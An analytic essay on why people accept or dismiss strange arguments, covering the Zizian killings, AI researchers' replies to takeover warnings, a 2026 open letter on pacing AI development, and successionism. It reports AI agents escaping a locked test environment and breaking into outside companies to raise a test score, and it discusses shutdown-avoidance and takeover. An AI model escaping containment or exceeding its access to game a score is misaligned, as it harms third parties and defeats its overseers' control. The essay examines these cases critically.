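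In the Pennsylvania case, the district attorney, Tanner Rouse, admitted, "we don't have a smoking gun". He relies on text messages and on shell casings from Michelle Zajko's yard in Vermont that match those at the scene, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. He says Zajko did not act alone, but he doesn't know who helped her. Ramer (2026) reports in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. The Vermont case has moved slowly. Keays (2026) writes in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that at a hearing in September, the judge told the lawyers she would now supervise the exchange of evidence.

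Nobody has charged LaSota with any of the killings, although authorities describe her as the group's leader. Federal prosecutors in Baltimore accuse her of possessing guns while a fugitive. She has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 15 years in prison (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). In November 2026 she dismissed her lawyer, and she will represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). She, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, also faced state charges in Maryland over guns, LSD and trespassing. The court suspended LaSota's state case in August, according to Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*. Ngo's account is hostile and counts eight deaths, while the Associated Press counts six.

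Even if prosecutors prove every charge, the case would only partly support Goetz's argument. The group did follow principles further than others in the community, who mostly went no further than giving up meat or arguing about decision theory. But thousands of people read the same forum and accepted similar premises, and hardly any of them are accused of violence, so something besides careful reasoning must have set this group apart.

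### Remedies proposed by rationalists

Goetz suggested some precautions, without much confidence. One was to be very careful when departing from everyone around you, though he added that most people are already too careful about this. Another was to treat repulsion at a conclusion as a sign that you may have lost a protection. Repulsion would keep many people from committing murder, but it has also helped preserve a lot of injustice. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and many of the rest would have described their disgust as a moral sense.

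Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, answered Goetz in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010). She agreed that theories often make people act worse, citing the early Communists and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician and mail bomber. She thought Kaczynski's beliefs were no crazier than many people's, but that he was unusually prone to act on them. She still rejected the idea that people are safer if they don't think, and argued that they should learn where their reasoning is reliable and keep consulting the habits and emotions it might override.

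In a later post Salamon described a child who insists, against the evidence, that she has spelled a word correctly, because she thinks admitting the mistake would mean she can never be a writer. She has put two questions in what Salamon calls one "bucket", and her denial protects her ambition. Once somebody separates the questions, she can accept the correction without giving up that ambition. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* treats this as the complement of Goetz's problem, in which a person joins two beliefs that were safe while separate. Salamon's remedy is attractive because it lets a person give up a blind spot after finding out what it was protecting.

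In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes finding the pseudo-historian Immanuel Velikovsky convincing, then Velikovsky's critics equally convincing, then Velikovsky's replies to them. He concluded that in ancient history his sense of being convinced was almost useless as a guide to the truth, so he should ignore it and keep to the standard view. Under this rule, a person may decline to act on an argument even if he can't say what is wrong with it.

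The rule is more reasonable than it looks. Suppose a woman meets 100 surprising arguments in a field she doesn't know, and 5 of them are sound. If 4 of the sound arguments and 57 of the 95 unsound ones convince her, only about 7% of the arguments she accepts (4 of 61) are sound. In her own profession, just 10 of the 95 unsound arguments might convince her, and about 29% of those she accepts (4 of 14) would be sound. Alexander likewise still trusted his own reasoning in most cases, and applied the rule mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about.

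In *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed that people do extreme things largely because they want to fit in with a group that demands them, more than because of arguments. ("EAs" are effective altruists, whose movement overlaps with the rationalists' and tries to do good as efficiently as possible.) Members compete to meet the group's standard, the moderate ones leave, and the standard rises. Iannaccone described churches as gaining strength when half-committed members left in a similar way. Habryka gave his explanation no more than about even odds, but it fits what prosecutors allege about Michelle Zajko, who, according to Rouse, became estranged from her parents the same year she became involved with the group. It also suggests that people can protect themselves, without any skill in logic, by keeping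 friends who don't share the group's beliefs.

The killings of January 2025 revived the discussion, and commenters cited Goetz's essay again in a LessWrong thread about how to respond sanely to the killings. The posts *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026) and *Beware Even Small Amounts of Woo* (April 2026) also link to the essay ("woo" is slang for mystical or pseudoscientific ideas). None of these remedies has been tested the way psychologists tested inoculation, so there is no measure of how many sound ideas they would make people reject.

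### What caution would have cost

A reader who followed Alexander's rule in 2005 would have ignored Yudkowsky, because the field was unfamiliar, the conclusion was bizarre, and the argument was hard to refute. Alexander doesn't apply his rule that way, and in 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI may destroy humanity. Rationalists noticed the danger early because they were willing to follow a strange argument, and AI researchers argued about the same warning for years afterwards.

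One commenter on Goetz's essay pointed out that most people say every life counts equally and enjoy films about saving the world, but that almost everyone thought the founders of the Singularity Institute were weird for acting on such beliefs. A critic replied that people objected only to a method that looked like science fiction, not to saving the world. Someone answered that anyone who really cared would at least have checked whether the idea had a good pedigree. This complaint about false rejection is fair, because a listener who dismisses a warning for sounding odd hasn't judged whether it is true.

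One early success doesn't show that this readiness to follow an argument is reliable, because it also produced Roko's basilisk. The success is also mixed. If Altman is right about Yudkowsky's influence, Yudkowsky helped to start two of the companies that build the machines he warned about.

Still, taking an argument seriously can mean investigating it or acting on it, and the two carry very different risks. The Singularity Institute's early work consisted mostly of essays, research and conferences, and anyone could examine its arguments and reject them. If Yudkowsky had been wrong about AI, the direct losses from that work would have been some donations and a few people's careers. A community can accept losses of that size to investigate dozens of strange arguments if one of them turns out to describe a real danger, but it can't accept members acting violently on even one that is wrong.

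## AI researchers and the warning that machines could take over

Others warned that intelligent machines might end human control before Yudkowsky did. AI researchers had been hearing the warning since before their field had a name, and most of them set it aside. They had more to lose by accepting it than the rationalists did, because most AI researchers regard a more capable machine as progress, and the warning implies that beyond some point it isn't.

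### Turing's two explanations

The mathematician Alan Turing described one form of this resistance as early as 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he answered nine objections to the idea that a machine could think. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He remarked that people seldom put it so openly, but that the feeling affects most of those who think about the subject. They like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation and in no danger of losing their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do. He offered no refutation and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

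This diagnosis fits the critics of AI better than its builders. People who spend their careers trying to make machines think have good reason to believe that machines can. They also have reason to deny that such machines would be dangerous, but Turing's objection covers that denial only indirectly. In a talk the following year, he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

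Turing also gave an explanation based on experience rather than wishes. People have seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly, limited and built for one purpose, and they conclude that machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A researcher who has switched off every machine she ever used may expect to be able to switch off the next one, whatever she hopes. Prior beliefs could likewise explain much of what looked like motivated reasoning in the gun-control experiment.

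### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned scientists in the journal *Science* that machines could take over. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. This belief comforted people because it seemed to mean that humans could always correct a machine.

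Wiener's main evidence was an IBM checkers program that studied past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people may eventually understand whatever a machine does, but because it works much faster than they do, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In two of his examples, a machine does harm without needing a will of its own. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. A military machine learns from war games whose scoring doesn't match what the country wants, and wins on points at the cost of national survival.

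Arthur Samuel, the programmer who had lost to the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

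Samuel was right that his program followed instructions, but this does not answer the example of the bottle factory. The factory's owner did specify what he wanted, and he did it badly. Samuel also conceded that a machine could have subsidiary intentions. A machine will do more of almost any task if nobody switches it off, so avoiding being switched off could be a subsidiary intention that no programmer thought of. AI safety researchers now call this tendency instrumental convergence.

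Samuel and Wiener both held to their positions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Wiener told an interviewer, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was real and came from "intellectual laziness", because the word "machine" kept people from finding out what machines could do. In draft comments from March 1981, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener, who had died in 1964, of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. Computers had by then done a great deal of good and taken over nothing, which supported Samuel's view, but Wiener had not said when the danger would arrive.

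### Four ways of setting the warning aside

Samuel's reply is one of four that researchers still give. The others are that the danger is too far off, that people can switch a machine off, and that the warning distracts from harm AI is already doing. Three of the four appear almost word for word in the survey of AI experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Any of the four can be an argument, but it is a defence if the person giving it would look for another premise, rather than change her mind, should the first turn out false.

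For decades, "too far off" was a good argument against working on AI safety. Nobody in 1960 could have known that the leading systems of the 2020s would learn from enormous quantities of text, so most safety work from that time would have addressed the wrong machines. But the argument depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose a researcher thinks that dangerous AI is probably 40 years away and that making it safe will take 10. She can wait, unless she also sees a 10% chance that dangerous AI will arrive within 10 years. Then she runs a 10% risk of being too late if she waits. The reply becomes a defence against the warning when a person's forecast shrinks from 40 years to 5 and she remains just as unconcerned.

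The modern form of Samuel's reply is that language models are tools without goals, and that people who talk about what an AI "wants" are projecting human psychology onto software. This is a sound reply to films about malevolent robots, but an incident in July 2026 shows its limits. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. People gave the agents the aim of scoring well, as Samuel would have expected, but that did not protect the companies. Wiener's warning never required machines to have a will of their own, so anyone who answers it by saying that they have none is using the reply as a defence.

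The same incident bears on the reply that we can switch machines off. The best case for this reply is that AI runs in data centres that need electricity and staff, and that companies do stop it. OpenAI paused its own training after the breach, but by then the agents had already broken into other companies. As Wiener pointed out, a switch is little help to people who learn too late that they need it. The reply is still an argument, because its premise can be tested and has mostly held so far. It becomes a defence against the warning when someone adds that we can *always* switch the machines off.

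Some critics complain that the warning distracts from harms AI already causes. Regulators and journalists have limited time, people harmed by biased or careless systems already need help, and talk of superhuman machines can work as advertising for AI companies. One of Field's respondents thought "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" a more pressing risk than AI that destroys humanity. This is a reasonable argument about where to spend effort, but it can't show that the warning is false, and using it for that purpose is a defence against the idea. It also seems doubtful that the warning distracts people, at least for the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on more than 10,000 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks and no less worried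 about present harms. Nobody has run a comparable test on legislators or funders, whose attention matters more.

### Redefining intelligence

All four replies leave open how capable machines are. People can also protect themselves from the warning by denying that a machine's latest skill counts as intelligence. Turing noticed this before machines had any notable skills. He wrote that describing how a machine could do something doesn't impress people much, because they think any mechanical method must be "rather base".

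Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) traces a large shift of this kind. Philosophers since Descartes had placed the human essence in reasoning. Once computers seemed to reason, writers moved it to the emotions. Isaac Asimov wrote that computers could not match the brain in feelings. Jacob Bronowski thought a machine could learn to avoid an action that had hit someone, but that only a human could avoid an action because it had embarrassed someone. Fred Hapgood generalised the point in an *Atlantic* essay from the 1970s. According to Longform's summary, *Computers Aren't So Smart, After All*, people value what only people can do, so a task loses its value once a machine does it.

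Sometimes people redefine intelligence because they have learned something. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing else. People who concluded that chess takes less general intelligence than they had thought were learning something about chess. Redefinition is more suspicious when people change the standard after every success, always to something machines can't do yet. They can avoid this suspicion by naming a standard in advance and keeping to it.

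Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested the habit in *The AI Effect* (2023). People who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as having a personality or a sense of morality, as more essential to being human than did people who had not. So reading about AI can change what people regard as essential to being human, much as Hong describes. But the participants were members of the public rating human attributes, so the experiments don't show that AI researchers respond the same way, or that people who do take the warning less seriously.

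Denials of particular capabilities are easier to check. One of Field's respondents wrote that current language models lack the depth and reasoning needed "to synthesise new knowledge". In July 2025, a few months after Field published the survey, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The respondent may have been right about the models of the time, and solving problems with known answers is little evidence that a model can synthesise new knowledge. But the results show that language models can now reason well enough to solve hard mathematics problems.

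Redefinition does nothing to reduce the danger Wiener described. His bottle factory would ruin its owner whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

### What AI experts told Field

Severin Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people with at least a year's experience in machine learning or a published paper. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 10% (111 people) replied, roughly two-thirds of them academics. Participants rated how well they knew eight technical concepts, then how far they agreed with nine statements, which Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. For five of the statements, the table gives the overall share who agreed and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

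| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

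None of the dismissals won a majority. Of the participants, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, and the overlap suggests that many experts discount the warning without rejecting it.

Field attributes much of the disagreement to unfamiliarity. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and just 21% knew it well or fairly well. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

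The evidence that unfamiliarity explains researchers' skepticism is weaker than Field suggests. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also had participants read one of three short warnings or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear change in their views. That counts a little against unfamiliarity as the cause, although a few minutes' reading doesn't make someone familiar with a literature. Field wonders whether some readers were being defensive, but they may simply have found the texts unconvincing, as did one participant who complained of naive extrapolation from a graph.

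The sample is also small. Only 87 participants reached the last part of the survey, and the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. People with strong views either way may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

### Motives on both sides

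People who build AI have reasons to believe it is safe. They earn high salaries, many own shares in their companies, and few people want to believe that their life's work endangers everyone. Researchers who accept the warning and keep building may feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, and some relieve it by deciding that AI should replace humanity.

People who warn about AI have motives too. A safety organisation raises money by persuading donors that the danger is serious, and a researcher working on the survival of humanity has a more important job than one working on routine software. Companies can gain if the warning makes their products sound powerful or leads to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Field's study began from the premise that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, though Field added that undue alarm also does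 harm.

A motive alone proves very little, because anyone who discusses AI for a living has one. People whose interests changed would provide better evidence, and Samuel is a small example. He worked for IBM, which sold computers, when he answered Wiener in 1960. By 1981 he was writing from Stanford and his opinion was the same, so salary can't be the whole explanation. Pride might explain it, since Wiener had used Samuel's own program against him, but Samuel may also have seen twenty years without a disaster as confirmation. Field's figures are also inconclusive. Industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but less likely to say that AGI is too far off or that we can always switch AI off, and only about 14 industry staff answered.

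Researchers could adapt the skin-cream problem by showing AI experts a table of safety-test results, with the headings swapped for half of them so that the same numbers made a model look safe to some and dangerous to others. They would compare employees who own shares in AI companies, safety researchers who depend on grants, and statisticians with no stake. If the first two groups made opposite mistakes, that would suggest motivated reasoning, though their different prior beliefs could also explain it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could retest the same people after they had sold their shares or changed jobs. They could also ask experts to write down which results would change their minds, then check a few years later whether those results had occurred and whether the experts had changed their minds. This would identify sceptics who keep finding new reasons to dismiss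 the warning, as well as believers who keep postponing the predicted catastrophe.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they wanted the ability to slow development but did not call for a pause.

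The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Of these, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By the next day there were more than 1,200, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work.

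The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count of the letter's signatories as a share of each company's staff on LinkedIn: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. These figures understate support among researchers because the staff totals include other employees, such as salespeople and lawyers. They also don't show why the other employees didn't sign. Some may have disagreed, and some may have feared for their jobs or distrusted the government.

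The people who signed are clearly less inclined to reply that the danger is "too far off", but it is less clear that they accept the warning itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was "softpedaling", since "emerging risks" could mean models that hack other companies or machines that wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks the drafters were right to make it so, because it let people with different views sign. The signers' comments do differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while his colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. The heads of several AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a blunter statement in 2023 that named extinction as a risk. The 2026 letter was new in the number of ordinary employees who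 signed it and in making a specific request.

Signing the letter required little of the companies, since it asked the government to act and left every company free to continue. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer a general slowdown but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A company could therefore continue even if its staff fully accepted Wiener's warning. A pause is better evidence of a change of mind than a signature, because it delays a company's work and costs it money. OpenAI did pause training that summer, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. But he was responding to a break-in that had already happened, which he said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", so the pause is weak evidence that a warning alone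 would have been enough.

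## The idea that AI should replace humanity

Some people agree with Wiener that machines could take over, and welcome it. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. It has supporters among eminent scientists, investors and the staff of AI companies, even though it would displace everyone and one might therefore expect almost any group's defences to stop it. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, argues that it appeals to people in the industry because it makes them feel better about building something they believe to be dangerous.

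### The case for a successor

Successionists usually start from the claim, which many philosophers accept, that a mind matters because of what it can experience or do, whatever it is made of. A machine might have richer experiences than any person, treat others more kindly, live for thousands of years and travel to stars that no human could reach alive. A universe full of such machines might then contain far more good than one full of people. Few of us regret that earlier apes gave way to humans, and successionists see no reason for the process to end with us.

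The roboticist Hans Moravec, author of *Mind Children* (1988), described the replacement of humanity by machines as an inheritance. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he calls future machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and bow out once they had nothing left to contribute. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, says that parents guide their children but let them become their own beings, and that AI will be no different. The comparison makes succession sound natural, although parents don't expect to be the last of their kind when their children grow up, and their children don't replace other people's children.

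The economist Robin Hanson insists that AI systems are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he uses the word as general Darwinian theory does, to mean anything that resembles an earlier thing and exists because of it. Genes are only one way to pass features on. A novel can descend from its author, and AI systems descend from us because they learn from human culture. Hanson adds that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He would favour the descendants that inherit most from us, need our help most, spread most widely and do least harm to our other descendants. An AI that replaced humanity would do badly on the last test, because human children are also our descendants.

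David Shapiro, a former successionist, still finds the argument from ability compelling. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), he borrows a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark in which a tree can hardly learn, a person can learn but can't redesign her body, and a machine could change both what it knows and what it is made of. That is a good reason to expect machines to surpass us, but whether they should replace us is a separate question. Tegmark himself campaigns for tighter control of AI.

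Other successionists appeal to fairness. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Tegmark, who heard them argue, tells the story in *Life 3.0* (2017). The philosopher Peter Singer popularized "speciesism", a term modeled on "racism", in the 1970s as a name for ignoring an animal's suffering because the animal isn't human.

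Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeals to physics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement in 2022 and posts as Beff Jezos, holds that matter tends to form arrangements that capture more energy, and that people should help by building advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if his physics is right, a natural tendency doesn't oblige people to further it, just as they have no duty to spread a forest fire because it uses up energy efficiently. Not all his admirers share his indifference to biology. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he also wrote that people will always be the masters of technology.

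Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, holds symposia about what he calls a "worthy successor". According to a press report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he invited people to a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge in 2025 to discuss an AI so wise that they would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Sigal Samuel of Vox attended another symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Faggella told that audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe. He said that humanity now carries it like a torch, but AI might carry it much further.

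In an informal conversation, a biologist said that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, although only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if nobody did. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learned from human writing, but by that standard a library would also preserve it.

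### Merger, handover and how many people agree

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the word "successionism" hides a larger group, the many people in Silicon Valley who dislike the idea of independent machines displacing us but hope to become digital beings themselves (*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, 2026). Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that merging, which Altman considers the best outcome, would also end the human species. Torres expects enhanced beings to see ordinary people as a waste of resources. That could happen, but Altman's idea of merging was broad enough to include becoming close friends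 with a chatbot, which would leave the species intact.

Musk later used the same image, posting on 5 October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (Torres, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. A bootloader has no further role once the main system is running, but Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

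The writer Ruxandra Teslo, who moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026, overheard people say that humanity could acceptably disappear if something better took its place, but she didn't think the view was common. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reported much more support for "handoverism", in which humans survive but give an AI authority over their future. Scott Alexander has written that he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had satisfied themselves that its aims were good. People can also accept handover out of resignation alone. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he didn't want permanent rule by AI but could see no other option.

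Vox calls successionism "not a fringe view" because the New York symposium drew staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. But those who attended didn't necessarily agree with it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Neither Teslo nor Vox counted supporters, so their reports show that some AI workers hold the view, but not how many.

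The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies hope for, in which nobody dies. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59% rejected living in a world under superintelligent AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. Since these futures still included people, support for a future without them is presumably even lower.

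### Kulveit's explanation

Kulveit asks why successionism would spread, setting aside whether it is true. He describes the brain as constantly making predictions, and says people feel uncomfortable when two of their models of the world conflict. A story that removes the conflict brings relief, so people keep it and repeat it.

He then lists the conflicts that AI creates. If an engineer works on making AI more capable and has heard the argument that AI could end human control, she finds it hard to think of herself as a good person. She may also grieve that her talents will soon be worth little, dread a catastrophe, and worry about ending up on the losing side of history. She has seen technology improve life for as long as she can remember, and finds this hard to reconcile with the thought that AI might end it. Kulveit expects the strain to grow as very capable AI approaches, and to be worst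 for those who know the people building it.

The engineer could relieve all of this by believing a story in which she is a hero on the right side of history and the future is good. Kulveit thinks nobody has to design such a story. People combine old ideas in conversation and online, forget most of the combinations, and repeat the comforting ones. Many settle for a milder story, such as that responsible people had better build AI before irresponsible ones do, or that the risk is small. These stories leave some of the dread, because AI might still kill everyone. Successionism is rarer, but it removes all of the dread by treating the loss of humanity as a success.

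Some of the old ideas, such as misanthropy and guilt over the treatment of animals, make the loss of humanity seem less serious. Others, such as AI consciousness and "mind children", make AI seem a worthier successor. Claims about the direction of history make the replacement of humanity seem unavoidable, and Kulveit notes that communists and fascists made such claims too. He also sees a resemblance to the Italian Futurists, who celebrated speed and violence. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* paraphrases their founder, Filippo Marinetti, who also co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto.

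Kulveit thinks AI gives ideas a new way to spread, because chatbot characters can now repeat them to people. Without moderation, the characters that last tend to claim to be conscious and win users' affection, as the "spiral" personas do. AI companies counter this, often by instructing their models to deny being conscious. He expects the result to be milder ideas, such as partnership between humans and AI or moral consideration for machines, which make successionism easier to accept without stating it. He offers no measurements for this and calls the overall effect unclear.

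### How an appeal to equality gets past people's defences

Kulveit observes that people don't scrutinize the charge of speciesism as they usually would, because it starts from a belief they are proud of, that it is wrong to dismiss someone for being different. Many people in the West grew up admiring civil-rights activists, so anyone who defends humanity against the charge may feel like the people those activists opposed, and may look that way to friends. The habits that protect a community from bigotry therefore also discourage its members from objecting to the charge.

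To get from equal concern to replacement, a successionist has to add that machines matter more than people. Singer asked people to give equal weight to similar interests, and under that rule a human being's interest in staying alive would count as much as a machine's. Abolitionists wanted enslaved people to live as free members of society, and they didn't propose that everyone else should disappear. Faggella adds the missing ranking when he imagines a being "above man as man is above rodents". But the civil-rights movement fought against rankings in which higher beings may displace lower ones.

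People who notice that successionists appeal to concern for machines could make the opposite mistake and dismiss all such concern. If a machine can suffer, its suffering matters, even if saying so helps successionists. Kulveit himself thinks it is unsound to flatly deny that AI has moral status.

### Whether dissonance changes minds

The discomfort in Kulveit's account is cognitive dissonance. Leon Festinger, who developed the theory in the 1950s, held that people relieve it by changing whatever is easiest to change. For an AI engineer, adopting a new opinion about the future would be easier than resigning, which would mean losing her salary and her colleagues.

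Festinger's most famous evidence came from a small group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter studied the group with the help of observers who pretended to believe. According to their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Martin announced after the date passed that the group's faith had averted the flood, and members who had avoided publicity began seeking converts.

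Thomas Kelly argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly opened archives, that almost the reverse happened. Members had tried to win converts well before the date, and afterwards Martin recanted and the group broke up. Kelly also found that the researchers had fabricated psychic messages and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority, so they caused some of what they observed. If Kelly is right, the classic case is not evidence that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent, though some movements do survive one, as the Jehovah's Witnesses did after 1914.

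Researchers usually test cognitive dissonance theory in the laboratory by asking people to write an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory, people who freely agree should move towards the view they defended, while people who are ordered to write the essay have an excuse and can keep their opinion. In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and a large team tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People given a clear choice moved no further than people given little choice, though both groups ended up closer to the view they had defended than people who wrote about something neutral. Volunteers may feel free to leave an experiment whatever the instructions say, so the study could have missed a real effect of choice, but the result is a serious failure for a central prediction of the theory.

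The essays did change opinions, though, which suggests a simpler mechanism. People may come to believe what they spend their time arguing for, even if they never felt conflicted. Someone who tells customers every day that AI will be wonderful might end up convinced. This would explain why AI staff think AI is good for people more easily than why a few of them think it should replace people.

The biographies of successionists only partly support Kulveit. Moravec published his book decades before anyone could have built the machines it describes. Hanson is an economist, and Faggella studies markets. One successionist who commented on Kulveit's post mentioned that he doesn't work in AI and so has none of the builder's temptations. Kulveit had answered a similar complaint by saying that the other strains, such as grief and dread, affect far more people than the builder's guilt does. Another reader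 thought Kulveit was still assuming that successionists feel as he does. This reader believed that most of them see progress as good, never seriously consider the downside, and have no fear to relieve.

A survey of AI workers could help decide between the two views. If Kulveit is right, engineers who think AI is dangerous and keep building it should find the idea of succession more attractive than colleagues who think AI is safe, and should lose interest in it after they change careers. If the other reader is right, the idea should mainly attract people who were never worried.

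### Explaining a belief and refuting it

One reader repeated an old objection to talk of mind viruses, that explaining beliefs by the comfort they bring, without considering that people may have reasoned their way to them, would cast doubt on nearly everything anyone believes. Kulveit replied that many ideas spread because they are useful, like the rule to stop at red lights. Successionism predicts nothing and solves no practical problem, and he says almost no philosophers endorse it, so he looks for another reason for its spread. This reply partly depends on the arguments for succession being bad, a question he had set aside.

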